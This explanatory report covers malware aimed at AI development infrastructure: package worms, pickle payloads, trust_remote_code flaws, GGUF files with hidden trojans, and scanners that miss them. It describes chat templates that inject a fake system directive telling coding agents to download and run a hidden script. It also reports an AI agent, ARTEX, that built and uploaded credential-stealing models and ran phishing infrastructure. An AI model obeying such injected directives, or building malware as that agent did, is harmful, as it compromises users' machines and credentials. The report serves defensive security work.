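# Malware aimed at AI software development infrastructure

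## What is AI development infrastructure, and where does outside code enter it?

AI development infrastructure is the machines, services and tools people use to build and deploy AI systems. It includes developers' laptops, the public sites they download code and models from, the rented computers they train models on, and the automated systems that package and release the result. Most of the software on it is written by people its users don't know. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other pieces of software they need in order to work. Following the dependencies of those dependencies all the way down gives 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Even a small project, which uses only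 part of such a stack, depends on more code than its developers could read.

A supply chain attack exploits this reliance by reaching its victims through software or files they get from someone else. When a victim installs an update or loads a model as usual, the attacker's code comes with it.

In March 2026, cyber security agencies from eight countries, including New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued joint guidance on the AI supply chain. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* treats malicious code and poisoning as separate dangers. Malicious code inside a model file runs on the computer that loads the file, and can steal from that computer or damage it. In poisoning, someone tampers with the training data or with the model's learned numbers (its weights) so that its answers become biased or go wrong at a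 hidden trigger. Poisoning changes the model's behaviour but does not execute foreign code on a machine, so it falls outside the subject of malware. The guidance also describes malware that an attacker has hidden in pieces among a model's weights, which falls within the subject because something on the victim's machine has to reassemble the malware and run it.

### One project from start to finish

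Suppose a developer at a small company wants a language model that sorts the company's support emails. The developer plans to take a published model, fine-tune it (train it a little further on suitable examples) and offer the result to colleagues. Each step brings something from outside onto a machine that holds credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that prove identity to a service. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password.

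| Step | What arrives from outside | Machine that handles it | Credentials usually within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install packages | Code from a package registry, with all its dependencies | Developer's laptop | Registry and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud keys |
| Set up a coding assistant | Extensions and MCP servers | Developer's laptop | All of the above, and API keys for model providers |
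| Open a notebook | Another person's code, and the packages it calls for | Laptop or shared notebook server | Cloud keys, database passwords |
| Download a model and a dataset | Model files, configuration, sometimes scripts | Laptop or training machine | Model hub token, cloud keys |
| Fine-tune on a rented cluster | Container images holding frameworks and system libraries | Cluster machines | Keys to storage, model hub token, the cluster's own service accounts |
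| Build and release | Build tools, security scanners, and the packages again | CI runner | Publishing tokens for packages, containers and models; access to production |
| Serve through a model gateway | The gateway's own package or container image | Production server | Keys for every model provider the company uses |

Packages come from a package registry, a public store of reusable code such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One install command fetches the package the developer named and everything it depends on. The code runs with the developer's permissions, either during installation or when a program first imports it, so it can access much of what the developer can. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that one npm worm, SANDWORM_MODE, targeted npm tokens, SSH keys (which open remote machines and code repositories), Amazon cloud credentials, password managers and the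 API keys of nine language-model providers on developers' machines.

The developer may also use a coding assistant, an AI tool that reads and writes code and can run commands. Developers extend these assistants with MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an AI assistant through the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server downloaded from the internet is another stranger's program on the laptop, and the assistant will call it with few checks. A notebook, such as a Jupyter notebook, is an interactive document that mixes text with code. Reading one is mostly harmless, but running its cells executes the author's code on the connected machine, which in a company is often a shared server close to the data.

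The developer gets the model and the dataset from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish either. Some model formats can run code when the model is loaded, and both models and datasets may come with scripts that the loading program executes.

Training then moves to rented machines, where the software usually comes as a container image, a bundle of an application with everything it needs to run. People build these images on top of other people's images, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no single list includes every package in the final one. When the chip maker NVIDIA patches one of its widely shared base images, the change reaches every training job and live service that inherits from it. Malicious code added to a base image would spread the same way.

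The continuous integration (CI) runner, a machine that automatically builds, tests and publishes software, deserves the closest look because it must hold publishing credentials and also runs plenty of outside code. A single runner may build container images, publish Python packages, export models and deploy them to production. In March 2026, this combination exposed LiteLLM, a popular open-source model gateway. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains that every build step shared one environment containing long-lived publishing credentials, which a compromised security scanner could read.

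A model gateway is a server that passes a company's requests to several model providers and stores the API keys for those providers. An attacker who controls it can run up charges on the company's accounts and read what its staff send to the models.

Most of these steps rely on source control and a secret store, so neither has its own row in the table. Source control, typically GitHub, keeps the code and its history, and the secret store gives credentials to automated jobs. CrowdStrike counts both among the six components of an AI-assisted pipeline, along with the registry, the coding assistant, the CI runner and the model provider. It observes that the pipeline depends on each component and that each is also an attack surface.

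### From one stolen token to many victims

The malware in these campaigns is typically an infostealer, which searches a machine for credentials and other valuable data and sends them out of the victim's systems. This transfer is called exfiltration, and attackers like to do it over channels that developers already use. JFrog's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* describes an attacker who used the Hugging Face model hub both to deliver malware and to store stolen data. Defenders search for such activity in telemetry, the records of processes, files and network connections on their systems. Endpoint detection software, such as CrowdStrike's, collects those records on each machine and raises an alarm at suspicious behaviour.

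A stolen publishing token is worse than stolen cloud keys, which give an attacker access to one company's cloud. A registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone with a valid token for it, so an attacker can publish a malicious version under a name that users already trust. Many users' systems then fetch the update automatically. A worm is malware that spreads by itself, in this case by using stolen credentials to publish infected code. According to CrowdStrike, the worm queries npm to identify the owner of a stolen token, lists that person's packages, inserts its loader into each one and publishes the results. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reports the same essential step in an earlier worm, which logged in to npm as the compromised developer.

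A small example with invented numbers shows how fast this can go. Mara maintains three packages, and a worm finds the token on Mara's laptop. It publishes an infected version of all three. Before the registry removes them, 200 machines install each, which makes 600 infected machines. Suppose that one machine in a hundred holds somebody else's publishing token. The worm now has six new maintainers, and if they resemble Mara it infects 18 packages and 3,600 machines in the second round, then 108 packages and 21,600 machines in the third. Each round is larger than the last by the factor

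packages per maintainer × installs per package × share of machines with a token = 3 × 200 × 0.01 = 6.

The outbreak grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If the registry acts quickly enough that only 30 machines install each infected package, the factor falls to 0.9. Keeping publishing tokens off ordinary machines also lowers the factor, because fewer infected machines hold a token the worm can use. Real outbreaks are less uniform than this, since the same machine installs many packages and a few maintainers own very popular ones, so the spread depends heavily on whose token the worm finds first.

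In August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a general-purpose storage library, and released a worm that researchers named ChainDrop. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400+ npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* reports that it reached more than 430 packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), from a company that sells security monitoring, found that the worm was built to infect every other package the maintainer had the right to publish, and put the monthly downloads of those co-owned packages at over 1.3 billion. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory, counted over 1,300 infected package versions, since one package can have several. The download and install figures measure the packages' normal traffic, much of it automated,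 and give little indication of how many machines installed an infected version.

Replacing long-lived tokens with temporary ones reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. According to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ChainDrop could also take temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub's CI runners. The attack chain can also begin with something other than a publishing token. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces a malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 to another tool's key, which staff had accidentally published in May and never revoked.

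### How attackers came to this target

In an early case from 2022, a compromised dependency of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for training neural networks, allowed the theft of SSH keys from the machines that installed it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites the case as a real-world precedent. The same method had long been used against ordinary software, and the users in this case happened to be AI developers.

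Malicious model files drew wide attention in February 2024, when JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and scanning packages, published the results of scanning new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 models with what the company called real, harmful payloads, after excluding false positives. Ninety-five percent of the flagged models used PyTorch, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary on the DeepLearning.AI site. The model that worried JFrog most came from a new user, baller423. When loaded, it opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and waits for commands.

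The address this model connected to belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy under another account carried a notice not to download it. JFrog set up a decoy machine full of fake secrets and connected it to the attacker's server. The server sent no commands, and the connection dropped after a day. JFrog concluded that researchers might have made the model, and added that researchers should not publish working exploits that connect to a real address.

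Most of the other models looked like harmless demonstrations, such as one that opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog wrote in the same post that most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to get code to run, which seems inconsistent with the earlier phrase about harmful payloads. An Ars Technica report, which survives as an excerpt in HITB's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), quotes the company as judging ten of the models "truly malicious". The well-known figure of 100 therefore counts models that ran hidden code, and perhaps a tenth of them would have harmed anyone. Later writers tend to drop this distinction. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), for instance, refers only to more than 100 malicious models. It also notes that models exploiting the same weakness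 were still appearing on Hugging Face in early 2025.

Meanwhile, attackers had found that taking over packages people already used worked better than uploading new ones and hoping for downloads. NCSC New Zealand mentions a published AI library that was compromised in 2024 and then installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on its users' machines. In September 2025, the first large self-spreading attack on npm, Shai-Hulud, reached over 500 packages and searched for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. Nothing in that alert singles out AI, and the same is true of the keyv library case a year later. AI developers share registries and build systems with everyone else, so much of the danger to them comes from attacks that don't specifically target them.

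In 2026, attackers targeted AI development tools more deliberately. In April, attackers hijacked the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool for 90 minutes, with a payload built to collect credentials from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) describes that incident and a 42-minute compromise of the training library PyTorch Lightning days later. In May, a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud published malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. LiteLLM (2026) told its users in a security notice that one of the two PyPI packages was the official Python package of the model developer Mistral AI. The source code of the worm used in the campaign is now public. According to Unit 42, this allows any competent attacker to repeat the attack and has made attribution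 harder.

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that a group linked to North Korea inserted a malicious npm package into 131 packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. In July, Hugging Face confirmed an attack on its own systems. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) attributes that attack to an AI agent. In October, a compromised release appeared of the npm development kit for Tensorlake, a platform for AI applications. *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (Socket, 2026) links this release to the August worm.

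Booby-trapped models also remain a threat, and AI agents can now be their source. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model to Hugging Face that contained a credential stealer in place of weights. The agent then ran the payload on its own machine, and the stolen data exposed its own API key and database password. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by JFrog, adds that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day and that JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

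## How can a downloaded model run an attacker's code?

A model on a hub is a folder of files, which Hugging Face calls a repository. The largest files usually hold the weights. The folder also contains a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a chat template, a documentation page (the model card) and sometimes a few Python files. An attacker can use any of these. Code can run when a program opens the weights, when the loading library imports the Python files, or when someone follows the instructions on the model card. A chat template rarely runs harmful code itself, but it can show an attacker's command to a person or coding assistant, who may then run it.

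### Pickle files are lists of instructions

In memory, a trained model consists of Python objects, mainly large tables of numbers called tensors and the structures that assign each tensor to its place in the network. To share the model, its developer saves these objects to a file from which another program can rebuild them. Pickle is Python's own format for this, and PyTorch has long relied on it. A pickle file records the steps for rebuilding the objects, and the loader carries out those steps.

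*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loading process in detail. The loader first finds the pickle instructions, which PyTorch normally packs into an archive alongside the raw numbers. A small interpreter inside Python then runs them in order, keeping intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Some instructions put an item on top, and others take items off and combine them. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns the top item, which is the finished object.

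An honest file rebuilds a tensor roughly like this:

1. Import the PyTorch function that assembles tensors, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.
3. Call the function with those arguments, and leave the result on the stack.

A malicious file uses the same steps to call a different function. Its instructions import the Python function that passes commands to the operating system and call it with the attacker's command. An ordinary pickle loader does not check whether a function belongs in a model. The command runs during loading, before the model produces any output, and with all the permissions of the person or service that loaded it. The remaining instructions can rebuild a working model, so the victim may notice nothing unusual.

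Pickle can call any Python function by design, so that it can rebuild whatever custom parts researchers save with their models. A restricted loader permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's version, called weights-only loading, has been the default since version 2.6. However, restricted loaders also block some harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which PickleBall, a restricted loader from 2025, failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. The failures included 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a popular family for detecting objects in images. Anyone who needs such a model has a reason to turn the restriction off, which again allows a malicious model to run an attacker's code.

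### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face introduced safetensors so that loading weights would no longer require running a program. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers follow. The loader reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of the format, describes safetensors as pure data with no executable logic.

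Over 700,000 models on Hugging Face used the safetensors format in 2025, according to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025). A malformed file, for example one whose tensors overlap, can still crash the program that loads it, according to the same paper. A crash interrupts work but gives the attacker no control over the machine. The format also cannot stop an attacker from hiding malware in pieces among the weights.

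Pickle seems to be getting less common among new models while remaining common among the models people use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent). Some of these repositories may also offer the same weights in a safer format, since publishers often leave the old file in place after converting a model. *PickleBall* (2025), which followed Hugging Face over a longer period, found that 21 percent of the models it studied existed only as pickle. Pickle-only models had more than 400 million downloads a month, and 29 of them were among the hundred most downloaded.

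GGUF, the single-file format for running language models at home, accounts for about 7 percent of the hub, or 226,310 of 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Safetensors' current share is harder to state because the hub has grown a great deal since the count of 700,000. The formats' shares would not add up to 100 percent, because one repository can hold several formats.

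A safer weights format protects only the weights. A repository whose weights are all in safetensors format can still contain Python files, a chat template and scripts, and the attacks of 2026 heavily used all three.

### Python files in the repository

Weights are useless without a program that applies them in the right order. For common architectures, that program is already part of transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the missing code, usually as Python files next to the weights. Without these files, every user would have to rewrite the architecture themselves. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose repository includes a Python file that defines its configuration.

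To load a model of this kind, the user calls the library's standard loading function with the repository's name. The library downloads the configuration file and finds an entry that names the Python files to use. A setting called trust_remote_code controls whether the library runs them. If the user has set it to true, the library downloads and imports the files, which executes them. The setting doesn't restrict what the code can do once it runs, so the code has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. PyTorch Hub, another site for sharing models, has a similar setting called trust_repo.

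Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. They selected most of them by tags and file names, so the number shows how common custom code is but is little evidence of how often it is harmful. It also suggests that people who try many new models will often be asked to turn the setting on. An attacker can exploit this by copying a good model, changing its Python files and publishing the result as an improved version. Hijacking a trusted publisher's account works even better, because the attacker can then change a repository that users have already reviewed. For this reason, ThreatRoundup advises developers to read the Python files and then load one fixed revision of the repository, so that later changes do not reach them.

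#### The agent that attacked itself

The fake Llama model of 24 November 2026, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, used this route. JFrog described it in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, JFrog concluded with high confidence that someone had used ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, to build, upload and test the model. The agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. Criminals had already been using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates, according to research by the security company Check Point, reported by Ofonagoro (2026) in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*.

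The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code on would have run the payload before the library read any weights. The agent had also put the payload in two pickle files. A user who kept trust_remote_code off could still have run it by loading the pickle files in an old version of PyTorch, or in a newer one with weights-only loading disabled.

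The payload collected the environment variables of its own process and of the main process in its container. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include API keys and database passwords. The payload also looked for the token that identifies a job to Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It then used a write token embedded in its code to upload what it had collected as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the attacker needed no separate server to receive the data.

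The payload first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, in the agent's own test. The data it posted included the agent's API key, its database password and a list of tasks. The data also showed that the agent was also running a phishing server and a pool of relays for disguising the origin of internet traffic.

The agent still went on to publish nine malformed repositories to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. A tokenizer splits text into the pieces that a model reads. Five hours after the first model, the agent published another, mistral-7b-utterance. It contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its payload searched for directories and database settings that seem to belong to a particular model-serving platform, so the operator may have had a specific target.

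Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories, but that count overstates the size of the campaign. Two were the models, nine were the tokenizer tests, and two were stores for stolen data. Both stores were empty, which is better evidence about victims than a download count, although the payload could have run on other machines and failed to send anything. The only confirmed execution was on the agent's own machine.

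#### When the setting did not hold

For about six months, a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library meant that a repository's Python files could run even with trust_remote_code off, which should have stopped them. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which entered the library with version 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025 and remained until version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026.

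*Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) explains how loading a model with the transformers library could run an attacker's code. The library copied values from the model's configuration file into its own internal settings without checking which of them an outsider should be able to change. One of these settings selected a kernel, a piece of optimised code for part of the model's computation. A malicious configuration file could set it to a kernel in the attacker's repository, and the library would then download and import that kernel's Python code. An ordinary loading call was enough to trigger this, and the library neither applied its trust_remote_code check nor warned the user.

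Underhill reports about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions before the fix. But only installations with an optional package called kernels were open to the attack, and that package is most common on machines with graphics processors. Pluto's researchers showed in their own tests that the attack could steal cloud credentials and API tokens, but this is not evidence that it was used against anyone.

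A related flaw affected version 5.2.0. The code for loading LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, could override the user's setting for trust_remote_code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Both flaws came from configuration files, which most people would regard as harmless text.

### Chat templates and the trojan behind the weights

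A chat template is a small program that turns the list of messages in a chat into the single continuous text that a language model reads. It is written in Jinja, a language for filling in text templates, and can contain conditions and loops. Each time the user sends a message, the software running the model passes the whole conversation through the template. The user sees only the chat window and can't easily notice any text the template adds.

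One way to abuse a template is to break out of the template language and reach the operating system. The first ARTEX model included an attempt at this. The attempt fails in transformers, which processes templates in a sandbox (a closed-off environment with few powers), but ThreatRoundup notes that some model servers use plain Jinja without a sandbox. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder ran code on the company's own servers in two ways, one of which was a break-out of this type through a dataset's configuration. The usual break-outs don't work in llama.cpp and similar C++ programs for running GGUF models, because their template engines don't run on Python.

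An attacker doesn't need to break out if they can use the template to persuade somebody else to run the command. Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that a GGUF template could carry hidden instructions, and Fogel and colleagues (2026) measured the attack on 18 models and four inference engines. Both worked with test models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the attack in real use. Düzgün writes for malspark, a project that also publishes an open-source scanner for GGUF files. A scan of Hugging Face's public model repositories on 26 November 2026 found five malicious ones, from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models (the latter are modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests).

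#### Mir2k's hidden program

Mir2k combined a template with a complete Windows program hidden in the model file. A GGUF file starts with a header and metadata, which include the chat template. Then come a table of tensors, some padding and the weights. The table gives the position of every tensor, so the loading software knows exactly which bytes to read:

end of model data = start of the weights + end of the farthest tensor, measured from that start.

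In an invented example, the weights start 6 megabytes into the file and the farthest tensor ends 5,600 megabytes later, at 5,606 megabytes. If the file is 5,618 megabytes long, the loading software never reads the last 12. The model works normally, and no warning appears. Mir2k put the trojan in this unread space, uncompressed in one model and compressed in the other. Hiding data this way does not work with safetensors, whose loader rejects any file that the listed tensors do not fill exactly. The template half of the attack would still work with safetensors, because models in safetensors or PyTorch formats carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

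A program at the end of a file does nothing until something extracts and starts it. Mir2k left that job to the user:

1. The template adds an instruction, written in French, that the model should begin every answer with a certain line for PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool.
2. The model obeys, and the line appears above an otherwise normal answer.
3. A user who takes it for part of the answer copies it into PowerShell.
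4. The line searches the user's folders for the largest GGUF file, copies the hidden program out of it and starts it.

Loading the model or chatting with it is therefore harmless as long as nobody runs the line.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The account uploaded its two working models with the trojan already inside but with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced the templates twice. The first replacement looked for the model file in a fixed download folder, and the second searched the user's whole profile so that it could find the file if the user had moved it. Anyone who inspected the templates before then would have found nothing wrong with them. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack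 that combined a program hidden behind the weights with a template activated days later.

The hidden program, named ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the machine remotely. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German follow-up to the report, it reads saved passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, although it cannot get past a newer form of encryption in Chrome. It also records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, targets two cryptocurrency wallets, and mines the currency Monero while the computer is idle.

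#### Templates aimed at coding assistants

The attack in the timdedid models was in their templates, not in a hidden program. It targeted coding assistants and other agents that can run PowerShell commands. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system directive to the model's input, instructing the agent to download a script from a website and run it in a hidden window. The website appears to have been a legitimate one that the attacker had broken into. Because the phrase is so common, almost any normal use would trigger the directive sooner or later, but a quick test with a greeting would not.

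In this version, an agent sends the model a question, receives a request to run a command and runs it, without a person having to copy anything. The attack still works only if the model obeys the inserted order and the agent can run shell commands on the machine without a human approving each one. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign knows what it would have done.

#### Downloads and victims

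The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November: 1,488 and 458 for the two from Mir2k, and 482 for the three from timdedid. The headline of the malspark report presents these downloads as more than 2,400 victims, though Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody has published a count of infected machines, and the number could be far lower. Mir2k downloads from before 26 November contain the trojan but not the template needed to extract it, and later ones infect only Windows users who ran the line. The timdedid models could infect only users whose agent had PowerShell access.

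By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of timdedid's model was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading and running models, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the copy's digital fingerprint exactly matched the one in the malspark report.

### Scripts that the user starts

The campaign with the largest download figure used the simplest method. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI systems, found malicious code in the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository as an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an added instruction to download the repository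 and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

Developers routinely run scripts to set up AI models, and this script appeared to do just that. It created a dummy model and printed fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested a check for damaged files. That function fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and passed it to PowerShell in an invisible window. By keeping the command on that website, the attacker could change the malware at any time without altering the repository.

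The command downloaded another script, which requested administrator rights, fetched an infostealer and set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore it. The infostealer then ran with the highest privileges on the machine. It collected browser passwords and cookies, Discord accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and files for remote logins, and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux and macOS, the hidden step failed without an error message, so most training servers, which generally run Linux, were probably unaffected.

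The victim started the program directly, so the attack did not depend on a weakness in any file format. Neither using safetensors nor leaving trust_remote_code off would have stopped it. The attacker needed only a convincing page and enough apparent popularity to attract visitors.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged that the attacker had almost certainly inflated these numbers. The strongest evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname with three digits attached. The downloads are harder to check because downloading a public model requires no account. A genuine download led to infection only if the person used Windows and started the script. HiddenLayer published no count of infected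 machines, so the number could be a tiny fraction of 244,000.

The attacker had been active for longer than those 18 hours. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script. An account called anthfu had uploaded them all on 24 April and named them after sought-after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The scripts fetched their command from the same address. On 26 April, the server that delivered the infostealer was also distributing other malware, which contacted a control server that researchers had already linked to a malicious npm package. HiddenLayer says the two campaigns may be connected and the fake models may have been part of a wider operation against open-source software.

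## Why do model scanners miss malicious files and flag harmless ones?

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on each model's page. For pickle files, it uses PickleScan, a static scanner, which examines a file without loading it. It also shows results from outside companies that sell scanning products, including JFrog and Protect AI.

### Looking up names in a list

PickleScan reads a pickle file's loading instructions and checks the names of the functions they import against lists of harmless and dangerous ones. The function that passes commands to the operating system is on the dangerous list, so PickleScan warns about any file that imports it. Qin and colleagues compare PickleScan with two other free scanners that work in much the same way. ModelScan flags only the functions on its list of dangerous ones, while Fickling flags nearly everything that isn't on a short list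 of approved functions. ModelScan also looks for custom code in models built with Keras and TensorFlow, two other frameworks for neural networks, according to its maker, Protect AI.

Static scanning is fast, taking about a fifth of a second per file in Qin and colleagues' tests, and it doesn't run anything in the file. But it is hard to tell from a function's name what a particular file uses it for. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Models in the YOLO family use it to rebuild their detection layers, and an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. A scanner that checks only names has to flag both uses or neither.

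Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result in popular, recently created repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Most were YOLO models that used getattr.

Other formats have the same difficulty. Keras models can contain Lambda layers, which let a researcher insert their own small function. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested three of Hugging Face's scanners and found that Protect AI's and JFrog's flagged harmless Lambda layers. PickleScan detected none of the study's attack files and classified a malicious pickle as "not a pickle". Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, so one scanner can make up for another's miss, but every scanner's false alarms also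 appear on the model's page.

### How malicious files get through

A list of dangerous functions is never complete. Python and its scientific libraries contain a vast number of functions, and some written for other purposes can also run a command. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tried 15 such functions on version 1.0.4 of PickleScan, which caught 11. The four it missed came from two scientific libraries. Adding them to the list would fix those four cases, but a longer list also flags more harmless models. Lists of approved functions can fail too. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, got test attacks past PyTorch's restricted loader, which uses such a list.

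A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that later loads it. In January 2025, the software supply chain security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious Hugging Face models that exploited this difference, a technique it named nullifAI. Each model's pickle instructions began with a reverse shell and failed with an error soon afterwards.

At the time, PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python's loader doesn't check the file first. It runs each instruction as it reaches it, so the attacker's command has already run by the time the loader reaches the damaged part. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two test files, one intact and one damaged, that only created a text file when loaded. PickleScan gave a warning for the intact file. It reported an error but no dangerous function for the damaged copy, which still created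 the text file when loaded.

The two models also used 7z compression where PyTorch normally uses ZIP. On the hub, PickleScan apparently did not recognise the files as pickles, and neither Protect AI's scanner nor the antivirus program ClamAV found a problem, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. But PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than a working campaign.

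Hugging Face removed both models in less than 24 hours and changed PickleScan to find threats in broken files. The fix still seems to work, since version 1.0.4 caught a test file that Ali and Case had built to cause an error during scanning. But PickleScan caught only three of the ten test files that hid the same kind of payload behind different packaging or damage, including that one. It missed all five compressed versions of Joblib, a format common in older machine learning, and an old PyTorch container format that PyTorch still opens.

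An attacker had used that old container in March 2026, in a fake Qwen2 language model that opened a reverse shell. The model stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that every scanner result on the model's page read "No issue" or "Queued". The file was 10.2 kilobytes, while a real model of the size stated in its configuration would need about 300 megabytes. Comparing the two sizes would have exposed the fake without analyzing the code.

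Hugging Face took the model down, but the mismatch remained. For their October 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues tested the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling on seven files that used packaging tricks, and none could scan any of them. They also found a new gap, in which a pickle refers to a dangerous function only indirectly. ModelScan read both test files for this gap to the end and passed them. PickleScan raised an alarm, but only because it did not recognize one of the imported names.

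### What the benchmarks measured

The table compares the tools using two studies from late 2026. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless files that a tool flagged, and the miss rate is the share of malicious files that it passed. Ali and Case used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models collected for the PickleBall study. Qin and colleagues used nearly all the same files and added several hundred more, for a total of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files.

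| Tool | False alarms, Ali and Case | Misses, Ali and Case | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Misses, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 6.3% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 0% |
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 10.7% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Fickling | 100% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelAudit | 36.1% | 2.4% | not tested | not tested |
| PickleBall (a restricted loader) | 20.2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
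| ModelShield (Ali and Case's own) | 0% | 44.0% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO (Qin and colleagues' own) | not tested | not tested | 0.7% | 0% |

The zero in the last column makes PickleScan look better than it is, because Qin and colleagues calculated each scanner's rates only from the files it could read. PickleScan could not read the seven malicious files with packaging tricks. If those count as misses, its miss rate is 7.6 percent. ModelScan's rates leave out the fifth of the whole collection that it could not read.

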